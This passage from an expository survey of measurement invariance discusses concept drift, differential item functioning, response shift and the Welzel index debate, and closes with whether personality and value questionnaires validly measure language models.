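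In every row, the intercept difference for "violence" is 1.2 higher than the difference for each specific act. Researchers can therefore tell without an anchor that two items have moved relative to each other, but not which of them moved. If loadings may differ too, they need an anchor to fix both the trait's zero point and the size of its unit.

### When most items drift together

If researchers don't know which items are invariant, they often use the data to identify them. One common procedure is purification. Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues used it in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* (2017) to check whether 450 psychiatric outpatients answered a questionnaire about distress in the same way at the start and end of treatment. They tested each item using all the other items on its subscale as anchors, removed the item that showed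 the largest change from the anchor set, and repeated this until no remaining item showed a significant change.

This procedure singled out two of the 41 items analysed, "I feel blue" and "I feel that I am not doing well at work/school". At equal levels of distress, expected answers before and after treatment differed by at most 0.20 points on the first item and 0.27 on the second, on a five-point scale. Jabrayilov and colleagues considered these differences too small to matter in practice.

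Another method chooses the trait difference that minimizes the sum of the absolute intercept differences. In the table, this is the first row, where the sum is 1.2. When all loadings are 1, the chosen trait difference is the median of the differences between the groups' average answers. Here those differences are 0, 0, 0 and 1.2, so the method gives 0, which is the correct trait difference.

Both procedures rely on most items being sound. Suppose the scale had instead asked about "violence", "abuse", "bullying" and slapping a child. The younger generation uses the three general words more widely and rates each 1.2 points higher, but its tolerance of aggression is the same. The median of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0 is 1.2, so the second method makes the younger generation look more tolerant. Purification gives the same result, because it first removes slapping a child, the item that differs from the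 rest, and the remaining three agree perfectly.

The correction makes the error worse because it discards the only item that still meant the same thing to everyone. The uncorrected average score differs by 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 points between the generations, while the "purified" estimate of the trait difference is 1.2.

Such a pattern is plausible for value questionnaires, because all three general words are among those linked to concept creep, and items that measure one value tend to use related words. Jabrayilov and colleagues acknowledge that if all items change equally, their method attributes the change to the trait and detects no problem. Wallin and Huang list widespread or mostly one-directional change among the field's unsolved problems. They recommend reporting how results vary under different plausible anchors. In this example, that would produce estimates of 0 and 1.2, and researchers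 would need evidence from outside the questionnaire to choose between them.

### Partial invariance and alignment

When only some items fail, researchers can still compare the groups by letting the intercepts or loadings of those items differ between groups while keeping the others equal. This is called partial invariance. In the first example, letting the intercept for "violence" differ gives the correct trait difference of 0.

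*Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) states that researchers can still compare averages if at least two intercepts per trait are invariant. With a single anchor, there is no second item to compare it with, so any item would seem to work. With two, researchers can check that both imply the same trait difference. But "violence", "abuse" and "bullying" would also pass this check, because items that drift by the same amount imply the same difference.

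Exact equality becomes unrealistic when there are many groups. A survey with 21 items in 30 countries has 630 intercepts, and some will almost certainly differ. One alternative is approximate invariance, which uses a Bayesian model to treat the intercept differences δ as small random deviations:

δ_jg ~ N(0, ω²)

If ω is 0.1, the prior distribution puts about 95% of the differences between −0.2 and 0.2, so no item has to be exactly invariant. However, the prior is centred on zero, which poorly describes a vocabulary in which most words for harm have widened.

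The alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014, is another way to compare many groups. It starts from a configural model, in which every country has its own intercepts and loadings, and searches for the country averages and variances that leave the simplest pattern of differences, with most items nearly equal across countries and a few clearly different. Researchers can then compare the countries' averages without choosing anchors by hand. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that the method assumes only a small subset of parameters are not invariant. Alignment would therefore have the same trouble with shared drift that purification does.

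### Differential item functioning

Test designers developed a parallel set of methods for questions with right and wrong answers, and these methods work equally well for yes-or-no survey questions. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups tend to answer it differently despite having the same level of the trait. A difference between groups in the trait itself is called impact.

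Item response theory, the usual framework for DIF, models the probability of each answer with an S-shaped curve. This keeps it between 0 and 1, which a straight line would not. In the two-parameter model, the log odds of answering "yes" are

log [P / (1 − P)] = (a_j + γ_jg) θ + d_j + δ_jg

The discrimination a_j corresponds to a loading, and d_j to an intercept. The terms γ_jg and δ_jg are the differences in discrimination and intercept, respectively, between group g and a reference group, for which both terms are 0. If only δ_jg is non-zero, the DIF is uniform, meaning that the log odds differ by the same amount at every trait level. If γ_jg is non-zero, the difference depends on the trait level.

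Suppose a survey asks whether violence is ever justifiable, with *a* = 1 and *d* = −1 in the reference group. The percentages who say yes would be:

| Trait level | Reference group | Uniform DIF (δ = 1.2) | Non-uniform DIF (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 55% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 90% | 50% |

Even with uniform DIF, the gap between the groups is 28 percentage points at one trait level and 17 at the other. In the last column, the groups answer identically at a trait level of 0 but differ by 23 points at 2, so a researcher who looked only at people with low tolerance would miss the problem.

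An ordinal model of a rating scale has a boundary between each pair of neighbouring answers. A five-point item has four boundaries, and each can move separately. The model can therefore detect when a group becomes more willing to choose 2 instead of 1 but no more willing to choose 5. A model with a single intercept for the item would show only a small overall change.

Simpler methods, such as the Mantel–Haenszel method, compare groups without estimating the trait. Mantel–Haenszel compares the groups' answers to one item among people with similar total scores, so the total score takes the place of the anchor. If several of the items in that total have drifted, people with the same total no longer have the same trait level, and the comparison can mislead.

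All of these methods also require knowing which group each respondent belongs to. Surveys record age and country, but not whether someone uses "violence" broadly or narrowly. Researchers can use mixture models to look for such hidden groups in the patterns of answers. For example, they might find one class of respondents who rate specific acts and "violence" alike and another who rate "violence" much higher. But this would not show why the classes differ. Wallin and Huang point out that the classes may reflect different ways of using the scale, or merely a trait whose distribution is not the bell curve assumed in the model. To find out, researchers would need to ask respondents what they counted as violence.

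### Alpha, beta and gamma change

When the same people answer a questionnaire twice, their understanding of it may have changed in between. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied programmes to change how organisations work, distinguished three kinds of change. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, reproduce their definitions:

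- Alpha change is a change in the level of something, measured with a constant instrument and a constant understanding of what is being measured.
- Beta change also involves a recalibration of the scale, so that an answer such as "often" stands for a different level than before.
- Gamma change is "a redefinition or reconceptualization of some domain", so that the two sets of answers concern different things.

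A value questionnaire is supposed to measure alpha change. Howard and colleagues independently encountered the problem in 1979 with a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard suggested that they now judged themselves by a stricter standard, and called this a response shift.

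Howard and colleagues added a "then-test" to correct for response shift. After the programme, participants also rated how dogmatic they had been before it, using their new standard. Suppose someone rated themselves 4 before the programme and 5 after it, but by their new standard rated their earlier self 7. The ordinary comparison shows a rise of 1 point, while the then-test shows a fall of 2. The 3-point difference between the original 4 and the retrospective 7 is the response shift.

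The then-test depends on memory. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a rival explanation for the test's results, in which people infer their past state from their present one and from how much they expect to have changed. Someone who expects a course to have improved a skill may remember being worse at it than they were. The method also needs respondents who lived through both periods, so it cannot compare the 1850s with today.

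Research on patients' quality of life now distinguishes three forms of response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* describes how a method by Frans Oort connects each of them with part of the factor model:

| Form | Example | Sign in the factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | After a kidney stone, a patient rates the same back pain 3 out of 10 instead of 5 | An intercept changes |
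| Reprioritization | After a car crash, friendships matter more to quality of life than physical fitness | The size of a loading changes |
| Reconceptualization | After depression, a patient counts exhaustion as part of mental health | An item starts or stops measuring a trait |

Once the model allows for these shifts, researchers infer the real change from the average trait levels. Jabrayilov and colleagues used a similar scheme for their outpatients, treating a failure of configural invariance as gamma change and a failure of metric or scalar invariance as beta change. They found no gamma change.

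However, these signs don't identify the cause of a change. In the four-item example, the younger generation redefined a concept by extending "violence" to insults and evictions, which seems to be gamma change. Because only an intercept moved, these tests would classify it as beta change, as if people had only begun to use the numbers from 1 to 10 differently.

Different methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same data. Schmitt and colleagues asked 110 students to rate their instructor early in a course and again around the first exam. They looked for beta and gamma change using the then-test, a series of factor models, and a comparison with the students' ratings of an ideal course. The first two methods gave reasonably similar results, but the third gave relatively different ones. On the items about student interest, for example, the then-test pointed to beta change, while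 the comparison with an ideal course suggested some gamma change instead.

### Tracing DIF to particular words

A DIF test identifies an item but not the word responsible. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) tried to find such words automatically. They used 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American pupils in grades 3 to 11, which schools in 20 states and territories tried out between 2013 and 2023. The questions were written under guidelines meant to prevent bias, so the researchers expected bias to be rare.

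For questions marked right or wrong, they measured DIF with the Mantel–Haenszel method:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α)

Here α is the ratio of the two groups' odds of a correct answer among pupils of similar ability. If boys' odds are 3 to 1 and girls' odds are 2 to 1 at every ability level, α is 1.5 and the statistic is −0.95. Values outside the range −1 to 1 count as at least intermediate DIF if they are statistically significant. In the comparison of girls and boys, about 6% of all the questions fell outside that range, roughly half in each direction.

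Maeda and Lu then trained a language model, DeBERTa, to predict DIF from the text of a question alone. They tested it on questions that were not in its training data, for eight pairs of groups. It explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white pupils, a comparison with much less data. They also used a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the predictions.

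Words such as "narrator", "summarize", "feelings" and "evidence" were associated with questions that favoured girls, and "growth", "decay", "rounded" and "nearest" with questions that favoured boys. A few results suggested possible flaws in the questions. The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour white pupils, and in one question the phrase "dog walks" favoured pupils without disabilities, some of whom may have had more experience of walking a dog. The associations with other words, such as "a" and "two", seemed to be noise.

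But most of the flagged words belonged to the subject the test was meant to cover. "Summarize" tends to appear in writing tasks, and girls may write better than boys who have the same overall score. The overall score depends mostly on other kinds of question, so the method flags the writing tasks. Removing them would make the test a worse measure of English, because it is supposed to assess writing too.

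The word scores also show only correlations. If the phrase "read the following story" is correlated with DIF, deleting it may not change the DIF, because one group may be better at reading stories. The scores were not very stable either. Two training runs for girls and boys that differed only in their random starting point gave word scores with a correlation of 0.60, so Maeda and Lu averaged the two.

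A value questionnaire can produce the same kind of false alarm. If two groups have the same overall score for fairness, but one cares more about equality and the other more about proportionality, an item about equal pay would show DIF. A word-level analysis might then flag "equal" even if both groups understood the word in the same way. As with the correction for "cruelty", deleting the item would remove a real difference in values.

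## What passing or failing an invariance test shows

Researchers often conclude that groups can't be compared if an invariance test fails, and that everyone understood the questions the same way if it passes. The first rule would forbid most comparisons in psychology. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* found 929 group comparisons in 96 articles, and only 4% of the comparisons came with an invariance test. The paper also reports 174 new tests, of which 26% reached scalar invariance, the level usually required for comparing averages, and 58% failed completely.

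### The record of two surveys

The best-known dispute is about the Index of Emancipative Values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel built from twelve World Values Survey questions. He designed it to measure how much people want control over their own lives and how far they grant the same to others. It averages four components:

| Component | What the questions ask | Correlation with democracy |
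|---|---|---|
| Choice | How acceptable are divorce, abortion and homosexuality? | 0.81 |
| Equality | Should men come first in education, jobs and politics? | 0.73 |
| Voice | How important are free speech and having more say at work and in government? | 0.58 |
| Autonomy | Should children learn independence and imagination, and not obedience? | 0.57 |

The last column, from Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), shows how closely each country's average follows an index of how democratic the country is in practice. Sokolov also tested the whole emancipative values index for invariance across ten "cultural zones", such as Latin America and the Orthodox East, with data from 2010 to 2014. The index failed even at the configural level, which requires only that the same items measure the same trait everywhere. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, below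 0.3 or not statistically significant.

Alemán and Woods had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, finding that the survey's value measures were mostly comparable only among a small number of Western post-industrial societies. Their evidence on emancipative values was thinner, however. As Sokolov points out, they tested only four of the ten zones, three of them with a single country each.

The choice component did much better. Across all ten zones and all the countries in the survey, it passed a test of approximate invariance, which allows small random differences between groups. Sokolov suggests that almost every society has long enforced norms about sex and family, so people everywhere have coherent views on them. Divorce and abortion are also fairly definite topics, which may help.

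The European Social Survey's value items have a mixed record too. According to Sokolov, researchers found invariance problems with its 21 Schwartz items, and Schwartz then developed a refined questionnaire that proved approximately invariant across European countries. Part of the trouble is that the original has only 21 items for ten values, so most values get two. Rudnev (2016) writes in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that the survey sacrificed reliability so that those few items would cover more of each value.

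Approximate invariance gives weaker assurance than its name suggests. The supplement to Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* cites research in which a prior variance of up to 0.05 caused no substantial bias in group averages. With a variance of 0.05, 95% of the expected differences between two groups' intercepts lie between −0.44 and 0.44. Differences of that size largely cancel out only if they are random, and they may not be, because related words may have widened in meaning together.

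### Whether the items have to agree

Welzel's first defence is that invariance tests are the wrong tests for his index. These tests assume a reflective measure, in which the trait causes the answers. Someone who cares a lot about fairness should then score high on all the fairness items, so the items should correlate and be interchangeable. In a formative measure, the items instead make up the quantity being measured. For example, a family's wealth is the total value of its house, savings and car, and it makes sense to add these up even if they correlate weakly across families.

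*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2015) uses the index as an example of a measure whose items may not correlate at all among individuals but which is still strongly related to other variables at the country level. On this view, the correlations within a country are irrelevant.

Rudnev had tried to test the index himself, but countries differed so much that his models did not converge. He objected that a formative score is ambiguous. A score of 0.5 could belong to someone who tolerates homosexuality, to someone who wants children to be independent, or to someone with moderate views on both, and it is unclear how one attitude makes up for the lack of another. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, answered that different mixtures are interchangeable if equal totals have the same effects, which he calls "compositional substitutability".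 Rudnev also called it authoritarian for researchers to decide by themselves what belongs to a concept. Welzel replied that, by this reasoning, medicine would not be allowed to define health.

Sokolov doubts that the index is formative, and offers a thought experiment in which the next survey leaves out the questions for one component. Judging by how researchers use the index, they could still estimate a country's position acceptably from the other three. But that makes sense only if the components are signs of something they have in common, as in a reflective measure. The components of a formative measure need not be related, so the others can't stand in for a missing one.

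Calling a measure formative makes little difference to the problem of word meaning. Researchers could define "tolerance of violence" as whatever number people give when asked how justifiable violence is. Respondent B would then be more tolerant than A by definition, although they agree about every act. The items in a formative measure don't have to correlate, but each item must still mean the same thing to everyone.

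### Weak correlations at the end of a scale

The second defence is arithmetical. As a country's average approaches the lowest or highest answer on a closed scale, there is less room for answers to vary together. In *Measurement Equivalence?*, Welzel argues that this weakens correlations between items for a reason unrelated to culture, so the weak correlations are not evidence of how people understand the items.

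An invented example shows that this can happen. People in two countries rate three acts from 1 to 10: hitting a stranger, hitting a spouse and breaking a window. Everyone understands the questions the same way. Each answer equals the respondent's tolerance plus or minus 1 at random, with 2 points added for the window. In the permissive country, half the people have a tolerance of 4 and half have 6. In the strict country, half have 0 and half have 2. Anyone whose answer would be below 1 must choose 1.

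| | Permissive country | Strict country |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, each hitting item | 5 | 1.5 |
| Average answer, window | 7 | 3 |
| Correlation between the hitting items | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Loading of each hitting item | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loading of the window item | 1 | 1 |

In the strict country, raising someone's tolerance from 0 to 2 raises their average answer about hitting only from 1 to 2, so the loading is 0.5. The window item is unaffected because its answers are far enough from the bottom of the scale. With enough respondents, a standard test would reject metric invariance, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the two countries understand "hitting" differently. Real items come close to this. In the German data on violence against other people, 85% of respondents chose the lowest answer.

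*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2022) replies that the argument overlooks factor models designed for ordered categories. Such a model treats a 1 as "1 or anything lower", so it can recover the stronger underlying correlation if its assumption about the shape of the distribution is roughly right. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model has little information to use.

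The reply is strong here because Sokolov used a method for ordered categories and the index still failed. A floor effect also weakens positive correlations without reversing them, so it cannot by itself explain negative loadings. Alemán and Woods's earlier result is more open to Welzel's objection because they did not make clear whether they had treated the answers as ordered categories.

Welzel's side maintained its position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), which presents a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration of the effect. The paper makes a good case that a failed test doesn't settle whether groups understand the questions the same way, but it doesn't follow that this index's failure is an artefact.

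### Prediction as a substitute for invariance

Welzel proposes a different standard, under which measures are equivalent "whenever they produce the same outcomes". The index does well by that standard. Sokolov notes that Welzel and Inglehart report that their value measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation between about 100 countries in matters such as economic development and institutional performance.

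Meuleman and colleagues object that this reasoning is circular, because correlating countries' scores with anything already assumes that the scores are comparable. Suppose three countries are equally tolerant of violence, but the richer a country is, the more acts its people call "violence". Their average answers might be 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2. The scores would then predict national wealth perfectly, but only because the word means different things in each country. Rudnev adds that anyone who looks for a variable that correlates with national income will find one, and that the correlation doesn't show what the variable measures.

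Welzel and Inglehart also argue that errors cancel out when researchers average over thousands of people. Averaging removes individual slips, but not an error that a whole country shares. Sokolov imagines two countries that should both average 3.5 on a four-point item. If people in one prefer extreme answers and people in the other prefer moderate ones, the averages move towards 4 and 3 respectively. Because a shared error tends to affect many items, it also inflates correlations between country averages. In one of Sokolov's simulations, it easily made them twice as strong as the correlations between individuals.

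The only estimate from real data is for the choice component, which had the best measurement properties. Its correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country was −0.499 with ordinary averages and −0.443 after correction for measurement error. The correction does not change the conclusion, but it might matter more for the other components, for which Sokolov could not calculate it.

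An index can also predict an outcome well when only some of its parts contribute much. The full index explained 68.5% of the variation in democracy between 60 countries, and choice and equality alone explained 66.1%. The full index's predictive power is therefore little evidence that its voice and autonomy questions measure anything comparable.

### Whether a comparison needs invariance at all

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) contends that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. One argument for this view is that an average can be meaningful even if its parts behave differently. A drug has an average effect even though it helps some patients more than others. Similarly, two countries can differ on average over a fixed set of questions even if the difference varies from question to question.

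The usual repairs, moreover, involve choices that the data cannot settle. Partial invariance sets aside the items that differ most, and those may not be the same items for every pair of countries. An extreme invented case has three items with loadings of 1:

| Average answer | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
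| All items | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Country Y scores 1 point higher than country X on two items and 2 points lower on the third. If researchers treat the two items that agree as anchors, Y scores 1 point above X. The same procedure puts country Z 1 point above Y, and X 1 point above Z. These three results can't all be true of a single trait. Analysing all three countries together would avoid the contradiction, but the researchers would still have to decide which items to trust. The countries' plain averages across the items are equal, and calculating them doesn't require that decision.

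This is a good argument against discarding items automatically, especially if an item differs because the groups really do differ in that part of the value. It is less helpful for deciding whether the groups understood the words the same way. A plain average correctly describes how people answered a given set of questions, but interpreting a gap between two groups' averages as a difference in tolerance still assumes that the wording didn't contribute to the gap. Defining tolerance as the average makes this assumption harder to see but doesn't remove it.

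### Looking for the cause

A standard invariance test shows that items behave differently across groups, but not why. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) suggests that this may be one reason researchers seldom run such tests. A related paper, *Don't let MI be misunderstood*, proposes treating a failure as a finding about the concept and its measurement. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A group difference in the trait that affects the answers does not violate invariance. If group membership affects an answer by some other route, invariance fails, and the researchers try to identify that route and include it in their model. The paper's example is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content.

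The same approach works for coverage. Suppose that, in both generations, people who use "violence" narrowly answer 1.5 on average and people who use it broadly answer 3.0. If 20% of the older generation and 80% of the younger use it broadly, the averages are 1.8 and 2.7. A researcher who also asked which acts people call violence could compare the generations separately among narrow and broad users, and the gap of 0.9 would disappear.

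Before making that adjustment, researchers have to decide which way the arrows in the diagram point. Adjusting for wider use removes a nuisance if that use comes from textbooks or news reports, but it removes a real difference in values if the use comes from greater concern about the harm insults do, as with "cruel" and the beaten dog. The answers don't reveal the direction, but researchers must state which one they assume when they draw the diagram. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* extends the approach to studies over time, where researchers may expect a concept to evolve and plan for it.

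### Passing with a nonsense word

If passing an invariance test guaranteed shared meaning, two groups answering about different things should fail it. Psychologists have checked this with "gavagai", the word from Quine's story about the linguist and the rabbit.

In 2017, Maul tested scales designed to measure nothing. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes the first of three studies, in which 400 people answered a questionnaire about whether intelligence can change, with "gavagai" in place of "intelligence". One item was "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The answers had a robust factor structure and high internal consistency, meaning that the items correlated strongly. People who can't tell what a word means may answer similar sentences similarly, and a factor analysis depends only on the correlations.

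John Protzko turned this into an invariance test in 2022. He randomly assigned 782 people to answer five items about the meaning of life and 718 to answer the same items about the meaning of "gavagai". Everyone also answered five items about free will. He then analysed the data as if both groups had taken the same questionnaire.

| Level | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.983 | 0.063 |
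| Metric | 0.981 | 0.063 |
| Scalar | 0.977 | 0.066 |
| Strict | 0.922 | 0.116 |

The data easily pass the metric and scalar steps by the common cut-offs of 0.01 for the CFI and 0.015 for the RMSEA. Most researchers stop there, and would have considered it valid to compare scores for the search for meaning in life with scores for the search for gavagai. The nonsense items were even more consistent with one another than the real ones, with standardised loadings of 0.91 to 0.94 against 0.81 to 0.93. Protzko concluded that passing does not guarantee that a scale measures the same thing in both groups.

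*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about the same comparison, reporting that it severely violated invariance. Both conclusions have some support in the numbers. The fit worsens sharply at the strict step, which also requires equal random errors. The chi-square difference test detects a problem earlier. Its measure of fit worsens by 29.7 at the metric step and 57.5 at the scalar step, whereas chance alone would produce a worsening above 15.5 only once in 20 times. So the data did contain signs of the difference, but the most popular rule was too lenient to detect them.

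The gavagai scale may also have measured something. When asked what the word meant, 65% of people said they didn't know, but the others guessed at things such as purpose, happiness or money. If many respondents substituted "purpose", the two questionnaires were more alike than they looked. That would make the result less striking, but the usual interpretation still wouldn't hold, since most respondents could not say what they had been asked about.

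*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* adds four experiments in which invariance tests detected a known change. In two of them, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of visual puzzle and then took intelligence tests. Their puzzle scores were too high for their general level, and invariance failed. In the other two, invariance held before a programme that encouraged people to think of abilities as changeable, but not after it.

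These results show that the tests can detect an influence that affects some measurements and not others, such as the puzzle video, which raised only the puzzle scores. One word widening in meaning is this kind of change, but "violence", "abuse" and "bullying" all widening together is not. Protzko's data also show that measurements can meet the usual cut-offs even when the subject changes completely.

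### Conclusions that do not depend on the verdict

Comparing the answers themselves does not require invariance. More Germans than Americans in the survey samples said that violence is never justifiable, and this is true even if the two groups understood the statement differently.

A comparison of traits can sometimes also hold when the test fails. Suppose all loadings are 1 and one group scores higher than another on four items, by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 points. The differences are unequal, so scalar invariance fails. The size of the trait difference then depends on the choice of anchor, but the first group comes out higher with every choice. If that group did not have more of the trait, differences in what the items mean, or some other influence such as response bias, must have raised its answers by at least 0.8 points on every item. That might be credible for four general terms of harm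 in surveys 40 years apart, but it is much less likely for four plainly described acts in surveys from the same decade.

The same question is worth asking after a pass, since the test cannot detect a drift that all the items share.

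## Whether the tests apply to a language model

Psychologists designed invariance tests to compare groups of people. A researcher comparing two language models has only one respondent in each group, which is too few to estimate a factor loading. To use the tests on models, researchers first have to decide what to treat as a sample.

### What counts as a respondent

Even a large sample is no help in estimating loadings unless the respondents' trait levels differ. Researchers have tried three kinds of sample:

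| Sample | What differs between respondents | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | Training, size and developer | Researchers usually want to compare models | Models are few, and many are related |
| Many runs of one model | Random choices of words | Runs are cheap and unlimited | The trait stays the same |
| Many personas in one model | The person described in the prompt | Samples can be large and varied | Answers reflect the model's idea of such people |

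When a test is given to many models, each model counts as one person, but the models are not independent. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a very small number of originals. There is also no agreed population of models to sample representatively, as there is of German adults. Sühr and colleagues add that a test may not work the same way even from one model to another, because developers fine-tune them on different data. Checking this for historical and present-day models would probably take dozens of each.

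Running one language model many times gives a large enough sample but not the variation that the tests need. In the factor model, every run has the same trait level, so the answers differ only by random error. If the researcher asks each question in a new conversation, the errors are unrelated and the items don't correlate. Ten thousand such runs would give a very precise average answer to each question but no information about loadings. If the language model answers all the items in one conversation, its answers may correlate, but that could be because it can see its earlier ones.

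Repeated runs still help to measure noise, as long as researchers don't count them as separate respondents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, analysed 15 runs of each model at a time and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so the 375 sets of answers counted as 25 respondents.

Personas restore the variation, since a prompt can describe a retired farmer or a young nurse. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance between simulated men and simulated women. The comparative fit index was 0.954 at the configural step, 0.953 at the metric step and 0.932 at the scalar step. The last drop is about twice the usual limit of 0.01, and the paper reports only limited evidence for scalar invariance. Even a clear pass would have shown only that the model imitates men and women in compatible ways, not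 that the model's own answers mean the same as a person's.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) made the more relevant comparison, between personas and real people. With one way of constructing the personas, five of the eight neuroticism items had loadings that differed significantly from the human ones. Such comparisons need a realistic standard, because two samples of people don't match perfectly either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated answers to a Lithuanian workplace survey, therefore also measured how well one group of people matches another.

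Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can run experiments on models that would be impossible with people, such as reversing the answer options for the same respondent or giving two models the same extra training.

### Trait and bias in 56 models

An early paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), reported that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers also did not reproduce the five factors that psychologists find in people's answers to the same 50 items.

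Meyer and colleagues tested 56 language models with 29 instruments. Five were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, and the other 24 measured willingness to take risks, using questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Anyone can download 46 of the models, while the other ten are proprietary and include versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Each model answered each personality item in a separate conversation. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people who completed the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who completed the risk measures.

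Their equation, x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε, leads to a simple test. Averaged over many items, a respondent's answers should be

ordinary items: θ + b

reversed items: 2m − θ + b

A higher trait level θ moves the two averages in opposite directions, whereas a higher bias *b* moves them in the same direction. The two averages should therefore correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in the trait and positively across respondents who differ mainly in bias. Over the five personality traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

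If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% among models.

Five models answered every item with the same number. Leaving them out reduced the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, still far from the human correlations. Sühr and colleagues explain why a researcher could miss such a model. If it always answers 4 on a five-point scale, its answers to the reversed items become 2 after flipping, and its average on a balanced questionnaire is 3. Average scores in one human sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would seem to have an ordinary personality.

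Bias can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Psychologists often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the items on a scale are strongly correlated. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. A high alpha on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has no reversed items, is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable concern for fairness.

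The shares of 81–90% describe differences between models and depend on how much the models' traits vary. If the trait had a variance of 0.01 and the bias 0.09, bias would account for 90% of the variation, even though both variances are small. Developers train most chatbots to be helpful and polite, so the models' traits may in fact be similar. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions. Their result is a stronger objection to ranking models, because an instrument with few reversed items would mostly rank these models by their biases.

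The cause of the bias is unknown. Some of the 56 models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, and each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire. A shared tendency to agree would instead push all the models towards the same end of the scale. This tendency, called acquiescence, is common in human surveys, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its effect there.

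### Evidence from value questionnaires

None of the 29 instruments measures values, so the results may not apply directly to tests that do. For the Portrait Values Questionnaire, GESIS recommends subtracting a respondent's overall average from each score, which removes any bias that adds the same amount to every answer. *AI and My Values* (2026) made this adjustment for the 57-item version.

A model's answers to value questionnaires can be a poor guide to what it writes. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, by Song, Choi and colleagues, compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with how likely the models were to write certain replies to everyday questions. The 104 questions came from chat logs and advice forums, and each had five possible replies. A group of 681 people had earlier rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted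 as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it.

The researchers ranked the ten Schwartz values for each model by both methods. Rankings from the 40-item and 21-item versions of the questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74, but rankings from the 40-item version and the replies correlated at only 0.31. Power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire for all eight models, and hedonism ranked lower.

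People's questionnaire scores helped to predict which replies they identified with, so this gap is not simply due to a bad choice of replies. But the replies measure values only roughly, even in people. The value a reply expressed explained 8.4% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 2.3% if there had been no connection. This roughness may account for some of the low agreement for models. The study also measured the probability of fixed replies, so it doesn't show what the models would write freely.

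Song and colleagues suspect that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer accordingly. To test this, they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the personality questionnaire before the rewrite and 24% after it. For the value questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

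They also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% on the original value items but made no difference on the rewritten ones. With only four pairs of models, this is suggestive at best, but it matters for semantic drift. If a model responds mainly to a familiar value word, a change in that word's associations could alter the model's score without changing its replies.

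*MindShift* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a different questionnaire, the MMPI, which clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. When prompts told large instruction-tuned models to lean towards or away from a trait, their scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The MMPI's built-in checks for inconsistent answers also identified models whose results were untrustworthy. These checks seem useful, but the response to prompts is weaker evidence, because a model can produce it just by matching the items to the instruction. For example, Song and colleagues found that telling models to answer as older or left-wing people moved their value scores in roughly the way those groups really differ, but produced no such pattern in the models' replies.

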